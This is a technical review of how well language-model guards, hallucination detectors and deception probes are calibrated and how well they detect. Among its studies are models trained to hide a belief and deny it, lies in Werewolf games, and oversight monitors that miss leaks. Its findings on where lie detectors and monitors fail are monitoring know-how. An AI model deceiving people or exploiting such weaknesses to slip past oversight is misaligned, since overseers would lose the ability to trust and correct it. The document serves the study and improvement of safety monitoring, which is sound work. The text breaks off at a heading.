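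Hu also measured ECE separately on harmful and harmless items. OLMo's gap between confidence and accuracy averaged 31 points on harmful items and 6 on harmless ones, while Llama-3.1-8B's averaged 3 and 73. The split shows which error each model makes, but it does not test calibration. Detector A's verdicts are perfectly calibrated overall, but their gaps would be 10 points on honest transcripts and 90 on deceptive ones.

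Small changes to the prompt can move a model's threshold a long way. On about 100 immoral and 100 acceptable actions from the dataset about everyday conduct, OLMo missed 80% of the immoral ones and flagged 3% of the acceptable ones. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", it missed 2% and flagged 73%. The threshold, measured by the criterion, moved from about 1.4 to −1.3, while d′ changed only from about 1.0 to 1.4. Rewording the instructions without swapping the letters preserved the direction of a model's errors in 11 of 12 tests.

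Thresholds also complicate Hu's comparison of the models' weighted errors. OLMo does best when at most 5% of content is harmful and both kinds of error count equally. But at 5%, OLMo misclassifies 12% of items, while flagging nothing would misclassify only 5%. The default thresholds suit a test set that is half harmful, so an operator whose content is less often harmful should adjust them before comparing models.

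### Stated confidence and token probabilities

The confidence that the models stated from 1 to 10 was better calibrated than their raw token probabilities in all six cases. The token probabilities were better at ranking errors, again in all six:

| Model | ECE of stated confidence | AURC of stated confidence | AURC of token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.088 | 0.067 | 0.048 |
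| Gemma-2-9B | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.082 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.086 | 0.102 | 0.096 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.166 | 0.152 | 0.137 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.040 | 0.305 | 0.246 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.189 | 0.329 | 0.300 |

A ten-point scale produces many ties, which may account for some of the gap in ranking. After temperature scaling, the token probabilities had a lower ECE than stated confidence for every model except OLMo, and they kept their better ranking. An operator with access to both signals should therefore recalibrate the one that ranks better.

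### Dedicated guards on the same items

Hu ran four guard models on six of the seven datasets, leaving out the one on everyday conduct because content-safety guards are not designed for moral judgements.

| Model | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | ECE | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the six general models | 32.9% | 18.2% | 0.205 | 0.140 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 0.155 | 0.094 |
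| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 0.092 | 0.069 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 0.178 | 0.174 |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | 0.076 | 0.083 |

All four guards were better calibrated than the average general model and raised fewer false alarms, but ShieldGemma missed half of the harmful items and Llama Guard 3 missed a third. WildGuard and Aegis had an advantage because their training data overlap with two of the datasets. On guard-dataset pairs with no known overlap, the guards' average ECE was 0.13, still below the general models' 0.205.

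A high miss rate can have different causes. Llama Guard 3's miss and false-alarm rates imply a d′ of about 2.1, close to Gemma's on the same six datasets, so a lower threshold might recover many of its misses, though it would also raise more false alarms. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, and the model missed most of the harmful items in BeaverTails, a dataset that covers 14 types. Recalibration cannot add harms that a guard's developers left out of its policy.

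Labels also differ between policies. Hu had two other language models relabel 150 items, and both agreed closely with the benchmark overall. Agreement was clearly weaker on the 25 items from the Aegis dataset, so some "errors" there may be disagreements about what counts as unsafe.

The recalibrated probabilities also depend on the balanced test set, in which half of all content is harmful. If only one item in 100 were harmful, a score that correctly meant an 80% chance of harm on the test set would mean about a 4% chance, and Llama Guard 3's precision would fall from 93% to 12%.

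### Three corrections on nine guards

Liu and colleagues had studied guard calibration two years earlier, in a paper at the 2025 ICLR machine-learning conference. They tested nine guards on 12 datasets. All nine guards were tested on models' responses, and six were also tested on users' prompts. No guard had an average ECE below 11%. For most guards, confidence clustered between 90% and 100%.

They then applied temperature scaling, contextual calibration and batch calibration. Averaging their results over the guards gives:

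| Correction | Average ECE on prompts | Guards improved | Average ECE on responses | Guards improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.1% | – | 21.3% | – |
| Temperature scaling | 20.5% | 4 of 6 | 19.8% | 8 of 9 |
| Contextual calibration | 21.5% | 5 of 6 | 26.4% | 2 of 9 |
| Batch calibration | 25.7% | 0 of 6 | 21.4% | 5 of 9 |

These gains are far smaller than Hu's, and the source of the calibration data explains part of the difference. Hu fitted and tested each temperature on items from the same datasets. Liu and colleagues fitted theirs on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that includes many harmless ones with alarming wording, and applied the result to other datasets. Fitting on XSTest lowered the first Llama Guard's ECE on one set of test prompts from 28.6% to 26.0%, while fitting on 100 examples from the same collection as those prompts lowered it to 19.9%.

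Even then, a calibration error of a fifth of the scale remained. On those prompts Llama Guard missed 61% of harmful cases and flagged 2% of harmless ones. Because the errors were so lopsided, recalibration needs an intercept as well as a divisor. The comparison with Hu is also loose because Hu used 10 bins and Liu and colleagues used 15.

Contextual calibration shifts scores in one direction, which can make the resulting ECE misleading. WildGuard assigned a 99.5% probability to "safe" when its prompt was a single space, so the correction pushed every score strongly towards "unsafe". ECE fell from 6.3% to 0.1% on HarmBench, where all 239 prompts are harmful, but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation dataset, where 69% of prompts are harmless. A guard that flagged everything with complete confidence would have an ECE of zero on HarmBench and 69% on OpenAI's dataset.

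WildGuard also had the most striking result under jailbreak attacks. Its F1 on the attacking prompts was 92.8%, and its ECE was 34.9%. F1 combines precision and detection rate in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

Overconfidence cannot explain most of WildGuard's ECE here, although Liu and colleagues treat this pair of figures as a warning about reliability and describe guards in general as overconfident. Confidence stops at 100%, so in a bin where it is too high, the gap cannot exceed the share of wrong verdicts. Overconfidence can therefore add no more to ECE than the overall error rate, and an F1 of 92.8% implies an error rate of at most 13.4%. If both figures describe the same verdicts, at least 21 of the 35 points come from verdicts that were right more often than WildGuard's confidence implied, which means the guard was catching most attacks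 but giving them scores that understated the danger.

Calibration also varied with the model that wrote the response. Llama Guard 2 had an ECE of 5.8% on 62 answers from Qwen and 39.4% on 33 answers from Zephyr, though chance accounts for some of that difference because the samples are small. Liu and colleagues recommend that developers publish calibration results with new guards, but they warn that calibration should not be the only criterion for deploying one, since tests of robustness and overall performance also matter.

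### Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard

More recent guards show the same separation between calibration and detection. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, compared 12 existing guards with their own LLaDA-Guard, which scores how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" each explain a text. The table lists five of the 13, and its last column gives false alarms on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing a mosquito.

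| Guard | Precision-recall area | F1 at a 50% threshold | ECE | Log loss | False alarms on PHTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.873 | 0.781 | 0.095 | 0.47 | 5.2% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.841 | 0.758 | 0.127 | 1.69 | 6.8% |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.927 | 0.848 | 0.109 | 0.48 | 23.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.941 | 0.828 | 0.138 | 0.48 | 19.8% |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.927 | 0.849 | 0.088 | 0.33 | 12.1% |

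Qwen3Guard 8B had the highest average area under the precision-recall curve of all 13 guards, but its ECE was worse than either Llama Guard's. Llama Guard 4 did worse than its predecessor in every column. Its log loss of 1.69 is more than twice the 0.69 that a constant score of 50% would give, even though it ranks harmful content fairly well. A modest number of extremely confident mistakes can produce a log loss this high, and recalibration could remove much of it.

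The models' ranking by ECE depends on PHTest, which is included in the ECE averages but not in the averages for precision-recall area and F1. Without PHTest, WildGuard's ECE falls to 0.088, below Llama Guard 3's 0.098, and Llama Guard 4's rises to 0.137, above Qwen3Guard's 0.122.

A model can also separate harmful from safe prompts well but have a low F1 at a fixed threshold. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, Qwen3Guard had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.90 but an F1 of only 0.69. NVIDIA's NemoGuard had a smaller area, 0.82, and a higher F1, 0.77. An area of 0.90 implies that Qwen3Guard would reach an F1 of at least 0.75 at some other threshold. Moving the threshold or recalibrating with an intercept would achieve that gain.

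Changing the threshold cannot correct some other mistakes. Lek and colleagues took 250 safe responses and paired each one first with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. A guard that judges the response should give the same verdict both times. The unsafe prompts raised the share of responses labelled unsafe by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard, 21 for Llama Guard 3 and 13 for Llama Guard 4. Liu and colleagues had found a similar effect in earlier Llama Guards by leaving the response blank. If the prompt causes a polite refusal and a harmful answer to get the same score, recalibration cannot separate them.

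Retraining a guard model can change calibration and detection separately. In *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), training Llama Guard models to give consistent verdicts across rewordings cut their ECE by 35–40% on BeaverTails. For the Granite Guardian models, which were already fairly well calibrated, the same training raised F1 and left calibration about the same.

Calibration figures for the same guard can also refer to different targets. *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measures how well guards predict the probability that a half-written answer will end up unsafe, which it estimates by letting the model finish the answer 16 times. On one dataset, the streaming version of Qwen3Guard had a Brier score of 0.115, against 0.014 for the paper's own guard. These figures are lower than ordinary Brier scores would be, because comparing scores with estimated probabilities instead of yes-or-no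 labels removes most of the irreducible loss.

### Predicting whether a verdict is correct

Some operators cannot recalibrate on their own traffic because privacy rules forbid anyone to read and label it. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, train a second model for this situation. This model takes the text and the guard's yes-or-no decision and predicts whether the decision is correct. They trained it on 12 of 13 labelled datasets at a time and tested it on the one left out.

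The most accurate versions used GPT-5.4 with ten labelled examples in its prompt. Granite Guardian 3.1 2B was right 58% of the time on average, and GPT-5.4 was 84% accurate at judging whether Granite's decisions were correct. For Qwen3Guard the figures were 68% and 79%. Because there are only two possible verdicts, reversing every decision that GPT-5.4 labels wrong gives a moderator with exactly the same accuracy as GPT-5.4's judgments. The improvement therefore comes from running a stronger model on the text, which goes well beyond correcting the guard's score.

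GPT-5.4 returned verdicts without probabilities, so Faulkner and colleagues studied calibration on smaller models. The best results for each guard came from fine-tuned language models:

| Guard | Best ECE | Best AUROC for correct against wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 0.206 | 0.781 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 0.223 | 0.766 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.216 | 0.732 |

The ranking was useful even though an ECE above 0.2 indicates poor calibration. Accepting decisions in order of predicted correctness lowered AURC from 0.33–0.44 to 0.17–0.22. An operator who tolerates a 10% error rate could automate 24% to 36% of decisions, depending on the guard. These figures pool all 13 datasets, so some of the gain may come from recognising which kind of dataset a text came from. Faulkner and colleagues advise against reading the probabilities as estimates of a guard's accuracy in production,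 and recommend choosing cut-offs from measured error rates.

They also tested how much the results depend on the second model's input. They gave a small neural network first a detailed numerical representation of each text, then a coarse, noisy fingerprint designed to protect privacy. For Qwen3Guard, switching to the fingerprints barely changed ECE, from 0.276 to 0.294, but lowered AUROC from 0.688 to 0.579. With the fingerprints, the network could approve less than 2% of Qwen3Guard's decisions at a 10% error rate.

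## How calibration is mistaken for the ability to catch deception and error

Calibration and detection ability are separate properties in detectors of lies and wrong answers, as they are in guard models. Some published conclusions about these detectors overlook this distinction. Other studies state it correctly but contain figures that would mislead a reader who saw only one of them.

### Suspicion in a game of Werewolf

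In *WOLF*, Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) ran 100 games of Werewolf, each with eight language-model players. Two Werewolves secretly eliminate other players at night. Four Villagers have no special powers, a Seer can inspect one player's role each night, and a Doctor can protect one player. By day the players debate and vote on whom to exile. After each public statement, the speaker privately records whether it was deceptive, and every other player gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 1. The speaker's record counts as the correct answer.

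Treating suspicion as a forecast of deception gives these results:

| Speaker's role | AUROC | Precision-recall area | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seer | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Doctor | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| Werewolf | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Villager | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.29 |

Agarwal and colleagues call the scores underconfident and their discrimination weak, and conclude that "calibration adjustments could improve detection without altering gameplay".

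The scores are badly calibrated. Speakers marked 69.4% of statements as deceptive, while average suspicion was only about 52%. Someone who ignored the debate and gave every statement a score of 69.4% would have a Brier score of 0.694 × 0.306, or 0.212, which is better than any role's.

The conclusion about detection does not follow. Under the equal-variance normal model, an AUROC of 0.56 implies a d′ of 0.21. Perfect recalibration would then lower the Brier score from 0.28 to about 0.21, but the players would still catch 14% of deceptive statements at a 10% false-alarm rate. Recalibration could improve detection only if the scores were in the wrong order, and Agarwal and colleagues report no sign of that.

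They also take the precision-recall areas as confirmation that a threshold on suspicion would be useful, but random scores would reach an area of about 0.69, the base rate of deceptive statements. The paper's headline precision of 71–73% has the same weakness, because calling every statement deceptive would give a precision of 69.4%. It would also give an accuracy of 69.4%, well above the 52% the paper reports.

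Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. Its counts by role imply a base rate of 73%, but its counts by type of deception imply 40%. According to the abstract, Werewolves deceived in 31% of turns, but in the table by role they marked 56 of their 74 statements (76%) as deceptive. The counts of right and wrong judgements give an accuracy and a detection rate of 57% each, but the paper reports 52% and 48%. By the same counts, players flagged 44% of honest statements as deceptive, a false-alarm rate only 13 percentage points below the detection rate.

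These discrepancies don't make the argument for recalibration sound. All four roles had a Brier score worse than 0.25, which is what a constant score of 50% gets at any base rate.

Suspicion may be more useful for identifying Werewolves than for detecting deceptive statements. Over the course of a game, suspicion of Werewolves rose from about 52% to 62%, while suspicion of Villagers stayed near 45%, so the players may have been learning who the Werewolves were. Knowing this is not enough to tell which statements were deceptive, because Villagers marked 71% of their own statements as deceptive, often because they had hedged or left something out.

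### The best-calibrated hallucination detector

*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compared six methods of detecting hallucinations, which here means wrong answers. Four small language models, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, each answered 50 questions from each of three datasets, for 600 answers in all.

| Method | What the score reflects | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Variety of meanings among five sampled answers | 0.083 | 0.527 |
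| Natural language inference | Whether the available evidence supports the answer | 0.368 | 0.584 |
| Self-consistency | Disagreement among five sampled answers | 0.372 | 0.638 |
| Self-evaluation | The model's rating of its own answer | 0.390 | 0.688 |
| Judge model | Share of claims that another model finds unsupported | 0.392 | 0.510 |
| Retrieval | Whether retrieved documents support the answer | 0.510 | 0.454 |

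Anyone choosing by ECE would pick semantic entropy, but its AUROC of 0.527 on 600 answers is only about one standard error above chance. Self-evaluation is best at separating wrong answers from correct ones, yet its ECE is nearly five times as high. Cherif correctly concludes from this that calibration and discrimination are distinct properties.

Cherif obtained the 0.527 after replacing each entropy score s with 1 − s, because the original scores were slightly higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. The paper says that this affects neither calibration nor the order of cases, but it turns 0.9 into 0.1 and reverses the order of every pair. Cherif also found the inversion in the same 600 answers that the final figures describe, so part of the 0.527's advantage over chance may be noise. For retrieval, the reversal made the ranking worse, since an AUROC of 0.454 afterwards means that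 it was 0.546 before.

Combining the datasets also lets a detector score well without telling right answers from wrong ones within any dataset. The models got 93% of the answers wrong on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, 74% on Natural Questions and 2.5% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. A detector that only output each dataset's error rate would have an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.91, beating all six methods on both measures.

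AUROC within each dataset shows this. For self-evaluation, it was 0.71 on TruthfulQA, 0.56 on Natural Questions and 0.72 on ARC-Challenge, although the last figure is based on only five wrong answers.

### What it costs to remove errors

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, used a simulation to test how useful well-calibrated scores are when the AUROC is about 0.7. They generated 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong, and drew confidence scores for the correct and wrong answers from two beta distributions with an overlap typical of current models. Isotonic regression then reduced the calibration error to 0.014, measured by a smoothed version of ECE. The AUROC for telling correct answers from wrong ones was 0.71.

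Suppose the model may decline to answer when its confidence is low, and its developers want wrong answers to fall from 25% of all questions to 5%. It must then withhold four-fifths of its wrong answers. With these scores, it also withholds 52% of its correct ones. For 10,000 questions, the results are:

| | Correct answers given | Wrong answers given | Wrong share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
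| Answer everything | 7,500 | 2,500 | 25% |
| Withhold low-confidence answers | 3,600 | 500 | 12% |

The model detects 80% of wrong answers at a false-alarm rate of 52%. Good calibration lets the developers predict this false-alarm rate from the scores alone, but it doesn't reduce it.

The 5% is a share of all questions, including those the model declines. One in eight of the answers it gives would still be wrong. To bring that share down to 5% with the same two distributions, the model would have to withhold far more of its correct answers, about 97%.

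The share of correct answers lost falls quickly as discrimination improves. Yona and colleagues put it at about 28% for an AUROC of 0.85 and below 5% for 0.95 or more. Most published AUROCs for realistic factual questions lie between 0.70 and 0.85. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task in one of the studies they review, but 0.527 in Cherif's experiments on small models. A method's AUROC therefore can't be carried over from one setting to another.

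Yona and colleagues also conjecture that language models may lack the information needed to separate their errors from their knowledge. The simulation does not test this conjecture, because it assumes that the two distributions overlap and calculates only how much the overlap reduces performance.

One proposal is that models give uncertain answers with a stated confidence level instead of withholding them. This keeps the correct answers available, but users still have to find out which of the uncertain ones are wrong. Errors made with full confidence would come with no warning.

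For work that aims to remove errors, Yona and colleagues recommend plotting correct answers against wrong ones as the cut-off for answering changes, and comparing methods at the same error rate. Otherwise, a developer can report fewer hallucinations simply because the model refuses more questions.

### A threshold that allowed too many false alarms

In work on deception probes, "calibration" often means choosing a threshold, and a mistake in that choice can change the headline result without changing the probe. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that a linear probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-alarm rate. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving at the UK AI Security Institute could match that performance only by reproducing an apparent discrepancy between the published method and its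 code.

The probe scores each token, which is a word or part of a word, and averages the scores over a response. According to the published method, 1% of harmless responses should exceed the threshold, so the threshold should be the 99th percentile of their average scores. The released code instead pooled the tokens from all the harmless responses and took the 99th percentile of the individual token scores.

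When the threshold was set as described, detection on Roleplaying, a dataset in which the model plays characters with a reason to lie, fell from 96% to 73.2%. The corrected threshold must have been higher, so the original one had flagged more than 1% of harmless responses. One possible reason is that long responses supply more tokens to the pool, so a few short responses with high averages would hardly affect the pooled percentile, even though each counts as a full false alarm.

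The probe's ROC curve did not change. The 96% and the 73.2% are two points on it, and only the 73.2% matches the stated false-alarm rate. That rate was measured on ordinary answers to everyday instructions, so honest answers in tense role-playing scenarios could set off the probe more often.

A badly placed threshold can also make a detector look worse than it is. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide something, such as an assumption that the user is female, and to deny it when asked. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of ordinary answers. These are the median results on the trained models:

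| Detector | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research's probe | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Probe applied after asking the model whether it lied | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Classifier based on answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.50 | 0.62 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of honest responses that pass, so chance is 0.5. Apollo's probe scores 0.52, which means its detection rate is only four percentage points above its false-alarm rate. Its AUROC of 0.75 suggests that it still separates deceptive from honest responses. Under the equal-variance normal model, a better threshold would raise its balanced accuracy to about 0.68. The probe in the second row has the same AUROC, so much of its apparent advantage may come from where its threshold happened to fall.

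Finding a better threshold would require labelled lies from models like these, which an auditor looking for an unknown secret doesn't have. A better threshold also wouldn't make the probes reliable. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

### Catching every lie by flagging almost half the truth

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained several probes, tested them on four kinds of lie told by Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, and reported both AUROC and the detection rate at a default threshold of 0.5. In one test, the model tried to convince a user of something false about itself, such as being human. A probe applied to the model's activations after a follow-up question about deception detected 100% of the lies at that threshold, but its AUROC was 0.54.

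These two figures set a lower limit on the false-alarm rate. If every lie scores above the threshold, every lie outscores every honest response below it, so AUROC is at least the share of honest responses below the threshold. Since AUROC is 0.54, that share is at most 54%, and the probe must have flagged at least 46% of honest responses, or about 45% allowing for rounding.

More generally, for a detection rate H and a false-alarm rate F at the same threshold,

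AUROC ≥ H × (1 − F)

A logistic-regression probe on another dataset caught 76% of lies with an AUROC of 0.31. By this formula, its false-alarm rate was at least 59%. Moustafa and colleagues use AUROC as their main measure and say that practical use would require strict limits on false alarms. But a reader who saw only the detection rates could mistake both probes for good detectors.

The reversed rankings in this study show why recalibration on one dataset may not help on another. When the model falsely denied having dangerous knowledge, a logistic-regression probe usually scored lies below honest answers, with an AUROC of 0.13. Reversing the probe's scores would raise its AUROC to 0.87 on that test, but lower it from 0.84 to 0.16 on the test with false claims about the model itself. No single remapping of the score can work for both tests, because a high score is evidence of honesty in the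 first and of lying in the second.

The activations contained more information than these probes used. When Moustafa and colleagues trained a new probe on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half, AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 1.00. Some of that performance may come from cues specific to each dataset, so the range is an optimistic limit on what a general detector could achieve.

The labels can be wrong too. In one of the four tests, a response counts as a lie if the model gives a wrong answer to a question about hazardous subjects that it had answered correctly in harmless contexts. Cooney and colleagues had a language model check the version of this dataset made with Llama 3.3 70B. The checking model disagreed with the supposedly correct answer in 34% of the samples marked as lies and 13% of those marked as honest. Calibrating a detector on such data matches its scores to how often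 responses are labeled as lies, which may differ from how often the model lied.

### From perfect scores to 7.5% detection

Results on familiar data can mislead as much as a bad threshold. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained five deception probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The training data paired 306 true facts with instructions to be either honest or deceptive. Each fact stopped five words early, so the text the probes read was identical in both versions and only the instruction differed.

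On facts held out from training, three of the five probes had an AUROC of 1.000. Bajwa and Poesio then tested them on 54 examples from a dataset called AI Liar and 742 from Roleplaying:

| Probe | AUROC on new data | Detection at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, last token | 0.696 | 3.3% |
| Difference of means, average over tokens | 0.679 | 1.8% |
| Logistic regression, last token | 0.571 | 2.3% |
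| Logistic regression, average over tokens | 0.722 | 7.5% |
| Logistic regression with learned weights on tokens | 0.685 | 5.5% |

At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe caught about 30 of 398 deceptive examples. The detection rates are rough estimates because that rate allows only about four false alarms among the 398 honest examples. But they are all far below what the near-perfect results on held-out facts would suggest.

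Most of the failure came from Roleplaying. In AI Liar, as in training, the honest and deceptive answers are identical and the context determines which is which. Four of the five probes had an AUROC above 0.95 on AI Liar. In Roleplaying the answers differ, and no probe had an AUROC above 0.706.

Platt scaling with a positive slope would change none of the numbers in the table.

AUROC can be a poor guide to how much a probe catches at a strict threshold. The study tested probes for sycophancy, or agreeing with a user's false belief, on arithmetic questions, a type absent from the training data. At a 1% false-alarm rate, one probe with an AUROC of 0.879 caught 20% of sycophantic replies, while another with an AUROC of 0.861 caught 5%.

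These results come from a small model, and Bajwa and Poesio attribute much of the gap between their results and earlier ones to model size. They note that Apollo Research's probe on a 70-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.964 on Roleplaying. The corrected detection rate on that dataset, 73.2%, is also still far higher than any in the table, though the two studies used different harmless examples to measure false alarms.

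### Detectors that do find deception

Some deception detectors discriminate very well, and one of the strongest doesn't produce probabilities. *DECOR* (Cai, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to break the information available to another model into single facts and weight each from 1 to 3 by importance. The language model then rates how far the other model's response omits, distorts, evades or obscures each fact. The deception score is the weighted average of these ratings.

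On 600 responses that human experts had labelled, the method reached an AUROC of 0.935 with GPT-4o as the judge and 0.974 with Claude Opus 4.6. The lowest AUROC across 15 judge models was 0.875. Under the equal-variance normal model, the method would catch about two-thirds of deceptive responses at a 1% false-alarm rate with an AUROC of 0.974, and 43% with an AUROC of 0.935, although the real scores may have a different spread.

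Reading the score as a probability would be a mistake. Suppose a response fully omits one decisive fact with a weight of 3 and fairly treats nine minor facts, each with a weight of 1. The decisive fact gets the maximum rating for omission and zero for the other three kinds of manipulation, an average of 0.25. The overall score is 3 × 0.25 / 12, or about 0.06, even though the response may be thoroughly deceptive. A threshold could still catch it if honest responses score lower.

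The elaborate procedure accounts for only part of the success. With GPT-4o, simply asking whether the response was deceptive gave an AUROC of 0.899, and an earlier method that scores a model's reasoning and its actions separately gave 0.931. These judges all had an advantage over a monitor in ordinary use if the material they read contained the relevant facts, because a lie about something outside the transcript would be harder to find.

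Performance also fell on longer conversations. In 47 dialogues of up to ten rounds, the new method had an AUROC of 0.654, while the simple question had 0.399, which is below chance. The new method's lead over the next-best result, 0.597, is uncertain because the sample is small and Cai and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.064 for their method. A monitor's operator should therefore not assume that an AUROC of 0.97 on single responses will carry over to whole conversations.

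### Recurring errors and what exposes them

The checks below need only the scores and labels an evaluator already has, except the test on new data, which needs labelled cases from another source.

| Error | Measurement that exposes it |
|---|---|
| Expecting recalibration to improve detection because the Brier score is poor | AUROC and detection at a fixed false-alarm rate, before and after recalibration |
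| Choosing the detector with the lowest ECE | Detection rates of all the candidates at the same false-alarm rate |
| Treating a low Brier score or log loss as proof of detection | The loss of a constant score equal to the base rate |
| Reading precision, accuracy or precision-recall area without the base rate | Precision and accuracy when every case is flagged, and the area for random scores |
| Reporting a high detection rate on its own | The false-alarm rate at the same threshold |
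| Assuming that a threshold meets its false-alarm limit | The share of new harmless cases flagged, counted in the same units as the limit |
| Taking poor accuracy at one threshold as proof that a score is uninformative | The full ROC curve |
| Crediting a detector for recognising which dataset a case came from | AUROC within each dataset |
| Expecting results on held-out cases from the training source to carry over | Detection on data from a different source, with the threshold already fixed |
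| Reporting fewer errors after a model starts declining more questions | The number of correct answers kept at the same error rate |

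## What does raise detection

Detection improves when a score carries more information about the target, so the remedy depends on where that information is missing. The input may not contain it, the classifier may not use it, or the final score may give the same value to cases the classifier could tell apart.

### A limit set by the input

Balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless cases that pass, has an upper limit that depends only on the input. Let P₁ be the distribution of inputs in harmful cases and P₀ their distribution in harmless ones. The total-variation distance between the two, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any set of inputs A:

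TV = max over A of [P₁(A) − P₀(A)]

TV is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. For every monitor,

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV

To prove this, let A be the set of inputs that the monitor flags. Its detection rate is P₁(A) and its false-alarm rate is P₀(A), so

balanced accuracy = ½ [P₁(A) + 1 − P₀(A)] = ½ + ½ [P₁(A) − P₀(A)]

By definition, the difference in the last bracket cannot exceed TV. A monitor that flags every input with a likelihood ratio above 1 reaches this limit, because its set A includes every input that increases the difference and leaves out every input that reduces it. Flagging at random cannot exceed the limit either, because it only averages over fixed rules.

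It also follows that the detection rate can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most TV. If TV is 0.2, no monitor can catch more than 21% of harmful cases at a 1% false-alarm rate.

At strict thresholds, however, the limit can be loose. For Detector B, the total variation distance (TV) is 0.5 whether the monitor has the full transcript or only B's score, so balanced accuracy cannot exceed 75%. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.56%, the monitor can reach a detection rate of 45% with the full transcript and only 3.3% with the score.

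### Nine monitors measured against the limit

In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) built a test that sets TV exactly. A user asks a service shared by several customers for a personal detail, and the assistant states a value. The monitor must decide whether that value leaked from another customer's data. For each of 40 kinds of detail, Xu prepared four interchangeable values, drew two at random and tossed a coin to decide which belonged to the user. A leaked value then looks exactly like a correct one, so TV is 0. To raise TV, Xu drew some leaked values from the wrong kind of detail, such as a blood type given as a delivery address. If a share λ of leaks is mismatched this way, TV is λ.

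Xu tested nine language models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. When TV was 0, all nine were at chance, which is the best possible result. When TV was 1, a 20-line program that checked for mismatches scored 100%, but the models averaged 60.9% and the best reached 70%. Xu then added an instruction to check whether the value was the right kind for the detail requested. Among the seven models tested with and without this instruction, average balanced accuracy rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. When TV was 0, the instruction left them at chance.

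A monitor can also fail because it lacks background knowledge. In another version of the test, TV was again 1, but the only sign of a leak was that the assistant stated one particular value of the right kind. The models had no information about which value that was, and they averaged 49.8%.

The models gave only yes-or-no verdicts, and some gave nearly the same verdict every time. A constant verdict has a balanced accuracy of 50% even if the model's underlying probabilities separate the cases, so part of the shortfall may come from a poorly placed threshold. These models are also well behind today's best. Newer ones might use the evidence better, but no model can do better than chance when TV is 0.

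### Adding a second execution

When TV is 0, only a different input can help. Xu ran each request again with the other customer's data changed, since a leaked value would change with it. The table shows average balanced accuracy on cases where a single transcript has a TV of 0:

| Monitor's evidence | Without a comparison rule | With a comparison rule |
|---|---|---|
| One transcript | 50.5% | 50.4% |
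| Transcript and second run | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| Transcript and the user's true value | 68.2% | 100.0% |

For the 50.4% figure, the models had to imagine the second run and compare it with the first. Their imagined value matched the real one only 1.2% of the time. A real second run adds information that the transcript lacks, and the rule helps the monitor use that information.

More runs improve detection further. If each run uses a random one of the four values, a leak goes unnoticed only when all k runs show the same value, which has probability 4^(1−k). The best possible balanced accuracy is therefore 1 − ½ × 4^(1−k), or 87.5% with two runs and 99.2% with four. Models told to compare only the stated value achieved 88.4% and 99.3%, in line with these limits.

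The method needs testing on each kind of misbehaviour. Xu also applied it to sycophancy by reversing the user's stated opinion in the second run. Balanced accuracy averaged 83.9% but ranged from 50% to 100% across individual models.

### When extra context changes the target

In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested how context affects Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that answers questions with probabilities instead of text. They added information to the input while keeping the cases and labels the same, across ten kinds of AI misbehaviour, including deception, prompt injection and reward hacking.

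AUROC clearly rose on only one of seven benchmarks when Jev received information that a monitor could realistically have. On that benchmark, showing Jev the prompt that gave the tested model a deceptive goal raised AUROC by 0.05. On a privacy benchmark, giving Jev a list of the secrets raised AUROC from 0.79 to 0.95, but the benchmark counts only leaks of listed secrets, so the list is part of the label's definition.

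Such gains can be misleading. On a sycophancy benchmark, giving Jev the correct answer to each question raised AUROC from 0.540 to 0.941, but the benchmark's label recorded only whether the tested model's answer was wrong. When Guo and colleagues used a label for whether the answer had moved towards the user's suggestion, the same addition lowered AUROC from 0.712 to 0.288.

### Stopping training at the best ranking

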